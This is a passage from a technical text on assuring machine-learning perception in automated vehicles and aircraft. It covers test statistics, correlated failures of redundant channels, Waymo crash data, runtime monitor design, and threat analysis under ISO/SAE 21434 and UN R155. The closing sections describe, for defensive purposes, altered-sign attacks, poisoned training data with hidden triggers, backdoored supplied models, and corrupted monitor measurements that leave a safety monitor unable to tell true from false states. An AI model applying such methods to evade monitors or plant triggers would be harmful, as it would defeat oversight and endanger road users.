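
Herd and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the starting assumption. Changing the assumed success rate from 10% to 90% raised the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3% and hardly changed the estimate for clear days. Wrong weather labels are more dangerous. When the researchers relabelled clear-day results as snowy nights or fog, the detector appeared to perform better in those conditions. The effect was moderate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, and much larger for fog.

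The paper reports that uncertainty rises with mislabelling, so the method does not become overconfident. But its formula implies that uncertainty falls for the situation that receives the wrong data. Moving 1% of the clear-day results into the foggy situation would add about 42 people to the 22 already there. The estimate would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty score would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. A team should therefore check the labels of rare situations by hand, which takes little time when there are only 22 people to check.

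Dividing operating conditions into finer situations also requires more data. If testers spread 29,956 signs evenly over the 1,728 combinations of conditions in Hawkins's table, each combination would have about 17. If the component detected all 17, that would show only that its miss rate for that combination is below about 16%. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old evidence as much weight as new, so its estimates can become overconfident if the component's performance drifts.

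### Two channels that fail on the same signs

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three sensors that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In testing, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If they fail independently, the estimated failure rate of the combined system is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100 times as many encounters to reach the same estimate.

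Now suppose that a single cause blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times higher, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters includes such a case.

A stop-sign detector with a monitor has the same problem. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 1,000, and the monitor, a second detector looking for the same signs, misses 10% of signs in its own test. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected miss in 10,000 signs, which just meets the limit. But the 10% was measured on all kinds of signs, and the calculation requires the monitor's miss rate on the signs that the first detector missed.

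Suppose 1% of signs are hard to see. The detector misses 10% of these and none of the others, which gives its overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses 60% of the hard signs, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.6 of all signs, or 6 in 10,000. This is six times the limit, even though each channel performs as its own test indicated.

Littlewood and Rushby explain this through the varying difficulty of inputs. When one channel fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail as well. The chance that both fail is

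P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are each channel's chance of failing on a given input, and the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same inputs difficult. In the example, the product is 1 in 10,000 and the covariance adds another 5. Separate development does not remove this term. Experiments with independently written programs have repeatedly shown that such programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. It helps more to choose a second channel with different weaknesses, such as a map, which glare does not affect.

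Testers can measure the overlap by running the monitor on the detector's actual misses. Collecting 100 misses at random would take about 100,000 signs, so in practice they would look for misses in hard conditions and weight the results. If the monitor failed on 10 of 100 independent misses, its true failure rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid estimating the covariance when the second channel is very simple. Their work came from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it faultless, but a much simpler hard-wired system backed it up. They call such a backup "possibly perfect", meaning that it might contain no fault that could cause a critical failure.

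They replace the backup's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect. They assume, cautiously, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. The system can then fail only if the main channel fails on an input and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect does not vary from one input to the next, so hard inputs faced by both channels cannot make these two events correlated. If both probabilities are known, the chance of system failure is at most their product. For example, if the main channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the backup has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 10,000.

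However, the same mistake may affect both channels, such as a shared requirement that omits temporary signs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, conservative value. In the example, this raises the bound to 1.1 in 10,000, slightly over the detector's limit. Assessors' doubts about the two channels can also be linked. If the main channel fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers of both channels understood the requirements. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", but this dependence between beliefs remains a difficulty.

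The argument doesn't help with a learned monitor, which certainly fails on some inputs. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound is just the detector's own 1 in 1,000. The software in a simple braking guard, of the kind used in a Simplex architecture, could more plausibly be perfect. In the stop sign example, the program that looks up the car's position on a map might be perfect, but the map will contain errors.

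### From test mileage to crash statistics

The zero-failure rule also applies to whole cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a death, or almost 14 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Strictly, every significant software change would restart the count. A company that builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving may never finish, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap".

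Driverless taxis have since covered comparable distances, though as a commercial service rather than as a test before release. In June 2026, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported new figures from the robotaxi company. Waymo counts 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March 2026, in five American urban areas, and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance:

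| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate, but chance still cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 340 expected. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 73 against an expected 139.

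The human figures come from police reports and official mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This comparison is much fairer than one with a national average, but it does not adjust for time of day. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Including them is right for judging the effect of replacing today's driving, but the comparison cannot show that Waymo is safer than an attentive driver in a new car.

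Waymo also assumes, based on a national estimate, that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

The data also has gaps. To match police records, the comparison excludes crashes in which the Waymo car touched nothing, so a collision between two drivers avoiding a stopped robotaxi does not count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury. Only three crashes meet that standard, so two late reports would reduce the improvement from 94% to 90%. The journalist Andrew J. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates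 called the data incomplete at the time of an earlier update. Waymo chose the method and published the results itself, but outsiders can repeat much of the analysis because Waymo releases the crash identifiers, which come from mandatory reports to NHTSA.

### What the record says about fatal crashes

Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and 220.6 million miles are too few to assess deaths alone. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about two deaths over that distance, but by chance would have none about 11% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore show only that Waymo's rate is below about 1.4 per 100 million miles, a limit above the human rate.

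The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But this inference depends on automated cars' worst failures being similar to those of human drivers. A software fault that makes a car fail to stop at high speed could be too rare to appear among three serious crashes and still cause most of the deaths.

The software has also changed over the many months of driving that the total covers. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million of those miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had between four and five, so the result supports a reduction of at least about 19%, compared with at least 82% for the whole record. Earlier versions provide relevant evidence if the changes were small, but someone has to show that they were for each update.

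## Designing runtime monitors

Tests may show that a detector misses 1 in 400 stop signs in low sun, but not which sign it will miss on a particular evening. The car therefore needs a runtime monitor, which checks the detector during the drive and can trigger a slowdown or another fallback.

### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Check for the stop-sign detector | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
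|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | Are the speed, rain and sun angle within the permitted ranges? | Driving in conditions that nobody tested | Any failure inside the ODD, such as missing a faded sign on a clear day |
| Sensor health | Is the lens dirty, the image washed out or the frame frozen? | Poor images, whatever the cause | Wrong answers on sharp images |
| Unusual inputs | How much does the image differ from the training images? | New kinds of scene, such as a sign half covered in snow | Errors on familiar-looking images |
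| The model's own uncertainty | How confident is the model in each detection? | Hesitation between two labels | Confident errors |
| Consistency between channels | Does the map agree with the camera? | An error in one channel | An error in both, such as a new sign that is hidden by glare and missing from the map |
| Physical plausibility | Does the sign stay in one place as the car approaches? | A sign that jumps or vanishes | A sign that the detector never found |
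| Timing | Does each result arrive on time? | A frozen or overloaded computer | A wrong answer that arrives on time |

Monitors that check confidence or plausibility usually need a detection to check. If glare hides a road sign from a car's camera for the whole approach, the detector outputs nothing, so these monitors can't flag the missed sign. The car then depends on a map, a check of the image itself or a rule about the angle of the sun.

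*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a simulated test of a monitor for a pedestrian detector. The monitor checked that the detector found any pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 90% of frames, with a confidence above 0.8. The detector broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of them. In one, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it was already tracking had disappeared. In the two runs the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. The high detection rate is partly a result of the test's design, which defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3.6% of runs.

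### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the component was trained. A common way to detect such inputs is to train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild familiar images. The autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

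However, the detector may handle an unusual image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 signs look unusual, and the detector misses 10 of these and 10 of the other 9,900. A monitor that flags every unusual image and no others will raise 100 alarms, 90 of them for signs that the detector found. It will also overlook 10 of the 20 misses.

The same problem affects any monitor that checks assumptions. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a violated assumption does not necessarily endanger the system. They propose working out in advance which assumptions matter in each situation. For their underwater vehicle, the assumption that the obstacle detector misses nothing matters only while the detector reports no obstacle. Similarly, glare that could hide a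 stop sign is dangerous near a junction but matters much less on a motorway, so a monitor for missed signs could ignore it there.

### Conformal prediction with nine images

A network's confidence score is often higher than its real chance of being right. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible labels, with a limit on how often the correct label will be missing from the set. It works as follows:

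1. Engineers set aside some labelled images that played no part in training. This example uses nine.
2. They calculate how badly each image fits its correct label. This "nonconformity score" could be the distance between the image and the average image with that label, measured in the network's internal representation. Suppose the nine scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, here 10%.
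4. On the road, the monitor scores each new image against every possible label.
5. For each label, it counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score, adds 1, and divides by 10 (the nine images plus the new one). The result is a p-value.
6. It keeps every label with a p-value above 10%.

| New image | "Stop": score and p-value | "No entry": score and p-value | Labels kept | Response |
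|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 4, 50% | 11, 10% | Stop | Accept |
| Sign in glare | 6, 30% | 8, 20% | Both | Alarm: ambiguous |
| Sign covered in snow | 12, 10% | 15, 10% | None | Alarm: unfamiliar |

The monitor drops the correct label only if that label's score is higher than all nine calibration scores. If the nine calibration images and the new image come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so this happens at most one time in 10. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which will cause more alarms. A stricter limit needs more calibration images. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999, because with fewer the monitor could guarantee that rate only by never dropping a label.

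The guarantee is an average over all images, so if 2% of signs are in low sun, a 2% error rate could mean that the monitor drops the correct label for every one of them. It also applies to the sets of labels rather than to the answers the monitor accepts. If the monitor rejects 900 of 1,000 images as ambiguous and makes 10 errors, all 10 could be among the 100 it accepts. The method can also only label signs that the detector has already found.

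Distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of images that arrive, breaks the guarantee. If low sun raised every correct label's score by 4, the nine calibration images would score 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, but the monitor would still drop any label that scores above 8. It would lose the correct label for three of the nine images, or 33% instead of 10%. Some of these images would have no label left, which raises an alarm, but others might keep only a wrong one. Calibrating separately on low-sun images would restore the guarantee in those conditions, if the car can recognise them.

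Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) provide an early test of this method in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*. They trained a network to place images of the same type of traffic sign close together, then compared each new image with the average for each of 43 types. With the error rate set to 1%, the monitor did not include the correct label among those it kept for 1.2% of test images, and it kept several labels and raised an alarm for 8.7%. With the rate set to 2%, the figures were 2.5% and 4.1%. The test used only about 2,660 images, so chance could explain why the errors slightly exceeded the set rates.

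Each check took 0.6 milliseconds on a desktop computer. An older version, which compared each image with individual training images, did better at 1%, with an error rate of 1.0% and no ambiguous sets. But it took 24 milliseconds per check and used 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 38 MB for the newer version.

These results came from recorded images with the same mix of conditions in calibration and testing, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs in low sun. The German dataset contains many frames of each physical sign, and the researchers do not report whether they kept these together when they divided the data. Boursinos and Koutsoukos add that the method performs worse on successive frames, where one image may not contain enough information. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, addresses this by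 combining evidence from several images and taking another from the sensors when the result is unclear.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 leads to a failure. A monitor detects 90% of these inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. For a million inputs, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Input leads to a failure | 900 | 100 |
| Input is harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |

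Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are correct. If each input is a frame and the camera records 10 frames a second, the monitor raises an alarm about every 9 seconds. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% without losing any detections.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by making the car react only after several alarms in a row. Suppose the rule requires alarms in three successive frames, and each failure lasts at least that long. If the monitor's errors in different frames are independent, it detects 73% of failures (0.9³), and only one harmless three-frame window in a million causes a false alarm. Almost every alarm that meets the rule is correct. But false alarms can also persist, for example when a wet road reflects the sun. If lasting causes like this trigger false alarms in 0.1% of harmless windows,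 only about 42% of the alarms that meet the rule are correct.

Requiring persistence also delays the monitor's response. Waiting for a third frame adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Waiting for a tenth adds 0.9 seconds and 12.5 metres, which is more than the 9-metre margin in the earlier braking example.

A monitoring rule designed for one purpose can be much too slow for another. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for an aircraft that taxis by camera. One of its rules raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing wanted its experimental taxiing system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. At 5 m/s, an aircraft leaving the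 centreline at 10 degrees would cross that limit in less than 2 seconds. The rule might still catch an aircraft heading for the edge of a wide runway, but it could not enforce Boeing's limit.

Graded responses avoid some of this delay. The car could ready its brakes after one alarm, slow down after three, and seek a minimal risk condition only after more evidence. If readying the brakes cuts their response time by 0.2 seconds, that offsets the wait for the third frame. But with one alarm every 9 seconds, the car must ready its brakes without passengers or following drivers noticing.

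### Three designs and their tests

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins. A neural network used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, and conventional software steered the aircraft. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance using GPS, edge detection in images and inertial sensors. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. If that estimate suggested the aircraft might break its safety limit, the system commanded it to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

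The team deliberately trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. It trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. The team's paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), concludes that the architecture kept the system safe despite the network's defects. Cofer's presentation gives no rates of missed or false alarms.

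*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), by DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, reports tests in a simulator and on a small aircraft. During the live test, the aircraft stopped when something obscured the camera. However, the test combined tools from three teams, and DARPA does not say whose monitor triggered the stop.

The variety of monitors is the best feature of this design, because glare that affects both the network and the edge detector does not affect GPS. The inertial monitor is useful only for short periods, because it takes its starting position from one of the others and a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration would put its position estimate 1.5 metres off after about 17 seconds. In a later presentation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) described a similar architecture for avoiding collisions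 in flight, but still expected vision systems to struggle to meet the highest assurance levels.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The Function Monitor compares the objects found by a camera model and a laser-scanner model. It checks only a zone around the car that grows with speed and braking distance, because disagreements about distant objects would cause needless alarms. The Anomaly Monitor looks for unusual objects or behaviour in the camera image.

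For the Function Monitor, the researchers put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model labelled it a truck, the laser-scanner model found no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone. For the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, it recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. Retraining had therefore moved responsibility for stopping the car from the monitor to the normal driving software.

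These demonstrations were staged and did not measure alarm rates. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. The design calls for a majority of independent models to confirm each object, but with only two models, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. If both miss the same person, they agree, so the Function Monitor raises no alarm. The planned switch to a simpler perception system without AI has not yet been validated.

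**EvoEye.** Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, published in July, tested their monitor only in simulation, using Baidu's Apollo driving software and the CARLA simulator. It is a small neural network that reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software over 10 frames and predicts whether the car will crash within 3 seconds. The researchers set its threshold to give false alarms on about 5% or 1% of safe frames:

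| Situation | False alarm target | Dangerous frames detected | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, cars cutting in | 5% | 47.0% | 20.4% |
| Motorway, cars cutting in | 1% | 17.6% | 30.9% |
| Junction without traffic lights | 5% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| Junction without traffic lights | 1% | 54.3% | 79.4% |

A larger share of warnings was correct at the junction than on the motorway, partly because 8.7% of junction frames were dangerous, compared with 2.7% of motorway frames. A false alarm rate of 5% means about 27 false warnings in a typical motorway run of 550 frames.

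Persistence rules, which require several warnings in a row, greatly reduced the share of crashes detected. At the 5% setting, EvoEye detected 81.3% of motorway crashes when a single warning was enough, but only 34.7% when 10 in a row were required. The same change reduced detection by SelfOracle, an older monitor that looks for unusual camera images, from 97.3% to 12.0%. Which monitor detected more crashes therefore depended on the persistence rule.

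When EvoEye gave three warnings in a row at the 5% setting, they came 2.3 to 2.5 seconds before the crash on average. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 23 metres to stop. It would otherwise cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, so the average warning leaves some time to spare. At 100 km/h it needs 78 metres, or 2.8 seconds of travel, so the average warning would come too late to stop for a stationary obstacle. A car cutting in is already moving, so avoiding it may take less braking.

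EvoEye also searches for simulated situations in which its predictions are wrong and retrains on them. After 50 extra runs, the share of dangerous frames it detected at the 5% setting rose from 47.0% to 53.9% on the motorway, but only from 76.3% to 77.6% at the junction. The tests used new variations of the same two situations, so they do not show how well the monitor would predict other kinds of crash. It would also be of limited use for stop signs, because a car can run one when no other car is around, and then there is no crash to predict.

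### Assuring the monitor

A monitor needs its own requirements, which engineers can derive from the target for the whole function. If the detector misses 1 in 400 signs in low sun and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the monitor and fallback together have to prevent at least 60% of those misses from becoming failures to stop. The monitor also needs a limit on false alarms, such as one unnecessary slowdown in 10 hours, and a deadline for raising an alarm. In the earlier low-sun example, the car had to start slowing at least 44 metres before the line, so even a correct alarm at 30 metres would be too late.

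The monitor's detection rate, like that of any second channel, has to be measured on the detector's actual misses. To show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 independent misses out of 29. If the detector misses one sign in 400 in low sun, collecting 29 misses would take about 11,600 approaches to signs in those conditions. Showing a rate of at least 60% with the same confidence takes only six out of six, or about 2,400 approaches, which is a good reason not to claim a higher rate than the safety argument requires.

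The test images must be new to both the detector and the monitor. A detector makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones and is often more confident about them, so a threshold set on those images could be wrong on the road. The team should set the threshold on one new dataset and test it on another.

Engineers need to know the monitor's longest delay under full load. EvoEye's reported 6.26 milliseconds is well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds, but a typical time does not guarantee that every result arrives by the deadline. The monitor may also crash, so a sensible design has it send an "all clear" in every cycle and has the car treat a missing message as an alarm.

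To check for common-cause failures, engineers can list everything the monitor shares with the detector, including the camera, power supply, clock, training data and labels. They can then cover the lens or delay the clock and see whether both fail. Different monitors can also fail from the same cause, so Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying their confidence levels. In their underwater vehicle, a blurry sonar image can cause either a missed obstacle or a false detection, and it probably also makes the distance estimate meaningless.

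Their paper also contains an error that shows why a monitor's logic needs checking. The text correctly states that missed obstacles matter when the detector reports none and false detections matter when it reports one, but the printed formula swaps the two. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles exactly when they are dangerous. Collins reduced the risk of such mistakes by generating its monitor selector from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code was correct, but such a proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

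### Can a learned monitor support a safety claim?

The main objection to a learned monitor is that it shares many of the detector's weaknesses. Nobody can fully specify what it should do, and unfamiliar conditions may affect both at once. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the networks they check. They can for a braking guard or a timing check, but a monitor that recognises harmful glare in an image may be nearly as hard to verify as the detector.

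Simple rules may perform badly. In EvoEye's motorway test at the 1% setting, a rule based on time to collision detected none of the dangerous frames, while the learned monitor detected 17.6%. Rejecting every learned monitor could therefore leave a car with no warning of some failures.

A learned monitor can reasonably support a modest claim backed by measurements, such as that it catches at least 60% of the detector's misses in low sun. A safety case should not rely on it to catch almost every miss, because showing that it does would take as much testing as the detector itself needs, and the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

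The claim also depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. If it can only make the car more cautious, a missed alarm leaves the car no worse off than it would be without the monitor, provided nobody has relaxed the detector's requirements because the monitor is there. False alarms can still cause harm, for example through rear-end collisions. A monitor that can restore normal driving needs stronger evidence. In the Collins design, one monitor checked whether images resembled the network's training data, and its output could help the aircraft recover from a slowdown or stop. If it wrongly classified an image as familiar, it could help return control to a network that was still failing, so the conventional monitors had to keep checking the aircraft's position after it started moving again.

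## Bringing cybersecurity into the safety analysis

The failure rates in the previous sections apply to a detector that nobody is trying to fool. When testers weight failures by the operational profile, a rare enough situation adds little to the failure rate, even if the detector nearly always fails in it. But an attacker can look for that situation and recreate it at a junction of their choice.

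Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that the detector misses it on 90% of approaches, and 200 cars with that detector pass the sign each day. At the permitted rate of one miss in 10,000, the detectors would miss an ordinary sign there once every 50 days on average, but they miss the altered sign about 180 times a day. Testing the detector on 29,956 ordinary signs without a miss would not have revealed this vulnerability.

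An attacker can also defeat redundancy. In the earlier example, a map caught 99 of every 100 signs that the detector missed, which would leave about two cars a day failing to stop at the altered sign. If the attacker picks a temporary sign that is missing from the map, all 180 cars fail to stop. Safety hardware may not help either. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) notes that researchers have disrupted "lockstep" chips, which run a program twice and compare the results, even though the chips had the highest automotive safety rating.

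Attacks that work in a laboratory can fail on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so hiding the sign for part of the car's approach is not enough. This could also help an attacker make the car register a false sign, because one brief detection might be enough. Security tests therefore need to cover the whole car as well as the neural network.

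### Where an attacker can act

| Point of attack | Example | Safety claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and scene | Someone alters a sign or dazzles the camera. | The detector misses at most one sign in 10,000. |
| Training data | Someone adds images with deliberately wrong labels. | Good results on the test signs mean good results on other signs. |
| Model supply | A bought-in network contains hidden behaviour. | The development records account for how the model behaves. |
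| Update channel | Someone installs a false update or blocks a real one. | The car runs the version that the testers examined. |
| Monitor inputs | The monitor receives a false speed or a false "all clear". | The fallback takes over in time. |

The table also shows which evidence to re-examine after an attack. If someone has tampered with the update channel, the detector's test results are still valid, but they may describe software that the car is no longer running. If someone has poisoned the training data, the test results are in doubt, because the model may behave normally until an input contains a trigger that no tester thought of.

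### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles. Its threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, is the security counterpart of a hazard analysis. For the stop-sign detector, the steps that Breier and Hou list would look like this:

1. **Identify the assets**, such as the camera images, the model's weights and the braking command, and the damage that could follow if someone compromised them. Here, the car enters a junction without stopping.
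2. **Describe the threats.** For example, someone makes the detector's output wrong.
3. **Rate the impact** on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. Entering the junction is severe for safety.
4. **Trace the attack paths.** The attacker could alter the sign, replace the model or tamper with messages inside the car.
5. **Rate the feasibility** of each path, from very low to high.
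6. **Combine impact and feasibility** into a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat, the team can use the most feasible one.
7. **Decide what to do:** avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. If the team retains it because of some assumption, it records the reason as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor.

Feasibility measures the effort an attack takes, so analysts cannot multiply it into a failure rate. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for five kinds of effort, and a low total means an easy attack. The levels below are illustrative choices for an altered sign, scored on the standard's scale:

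| Factor | First attacker | Attacker with a published method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 24, low | 5, high |

When the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 3 for the first attacker and 5 for the second. Publishing the method therefore changes the rating immediately, even though the car is the same.

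Secrecy is also a weak defence. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) found that when an attack on a lane-keeping system no longer required knowledge of the vehicle, its score fell from 21 to 8. The lower score raised the attack's feasibility by two levels, while its impact stayed the same.

The standard's two other example methods give every attack that needs physical access a "very low" rating. One of them multiplies 8.22 by four weights. With the weight for physical access, the result cannot exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. It is unclear whether altering a sign counts as physical access, because the attacker touches the sign and not the car. If the analyst decides that it does, the risk falls to 2. The same attack can therefore have a risk of 2, 3 or 5, depending on the method and the assumed attacker.

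Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort needed to attack learned models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value could represent it. A team should therefore show the safety engineers both the rating and the assumptions behind it. Breier and Hou's rule for hardware is to give a design no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

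UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. It works in five stages:

1. The manufacturer sets up a management system that covers development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of that type is still in use. An authority certifies the system for up to three years.
2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer assesses the risks to the critical parts, including how they interact with each other and with outside systems.
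3. It adds proportionate protections and tests them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on high risks.
4. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer watches for attacks and new vulnerabilities, keeps data for investigations and deals with serious problems "within a reasonable timeframe".
5. It reports to the authority at least once a year, and also notifies it of changes that affect cybersecurity. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

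The regulation's list of threats includes misuse of diagnostic access, blocked updates and tampering with what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention poisoned training data or altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the omission does not excuse them from analysing these attacks.

However, two teams could easily both overlook an altered sign, each reasonably believing that the other is responsible. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign touches no component. ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, excludes cybersecurity threats. The project therefore has to assign responsibility for altered signs explicitly to one of the teams.

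The manufacturer also remains responsible for models it buys from others. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, and they must pass security requirements to any supplier that could introduce a risk. For the detector, that would include the companies that supply the pretrained network and the labels.

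The regulation does not say how long a "reasonable timeframe" is. Threat analysis can be slow. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) cites interviews in which 15 practitioners called it labour-intensive and found the available threat catalogues unsatisfactory. Language models may speed it up. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to generate attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways to reach an attacker's goal, and reports better results than human experts in six scenarios. Attackers can use similar tools, so manufacturers should plan for less time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use, although the six scenarios do not show how much less.

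### When the monitor's measurements are under attack

A runtime monitor needs a roughly accurate estimate of the system's state to apply its switching rule. Suppose a car with a braking guard is 15 metres from an obstacle, and one speed sensor reads 15 m/s while another reads 7.5 m/s. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop at the higher speed and 8.4 metres at the lower one. If an attacker could control either sensor, the guard cannot determine from these readings whether the car can stop in time. A third speed sensor would allow it to do so, provided the attacker can corrupt only one of the three.

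In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026), Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for mobile phone networks. A learned controller balances the load between radio cells, and a monitor switches to a fallback controller if cells risk overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own.

Suppose the attacker controls *q* measurement channels, the measurements contain no noise and the monitor reacts instantly. The monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the learned controller too early if and only if the remaining channels still determine the system's state after the removal of any 2*q* channels. The number is doubled because the attacker can alter *q* channels to fit a false state. The true state then explains the measurements if those *q* channels are corrupt, and the false state explains them if a different *q* are. If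 one state is safe and the other is not, no amount of computing power can tell the monitor which is real. (The "only if" half of the proof also assumes that the compromised controller can steer the system into the hidden state.)

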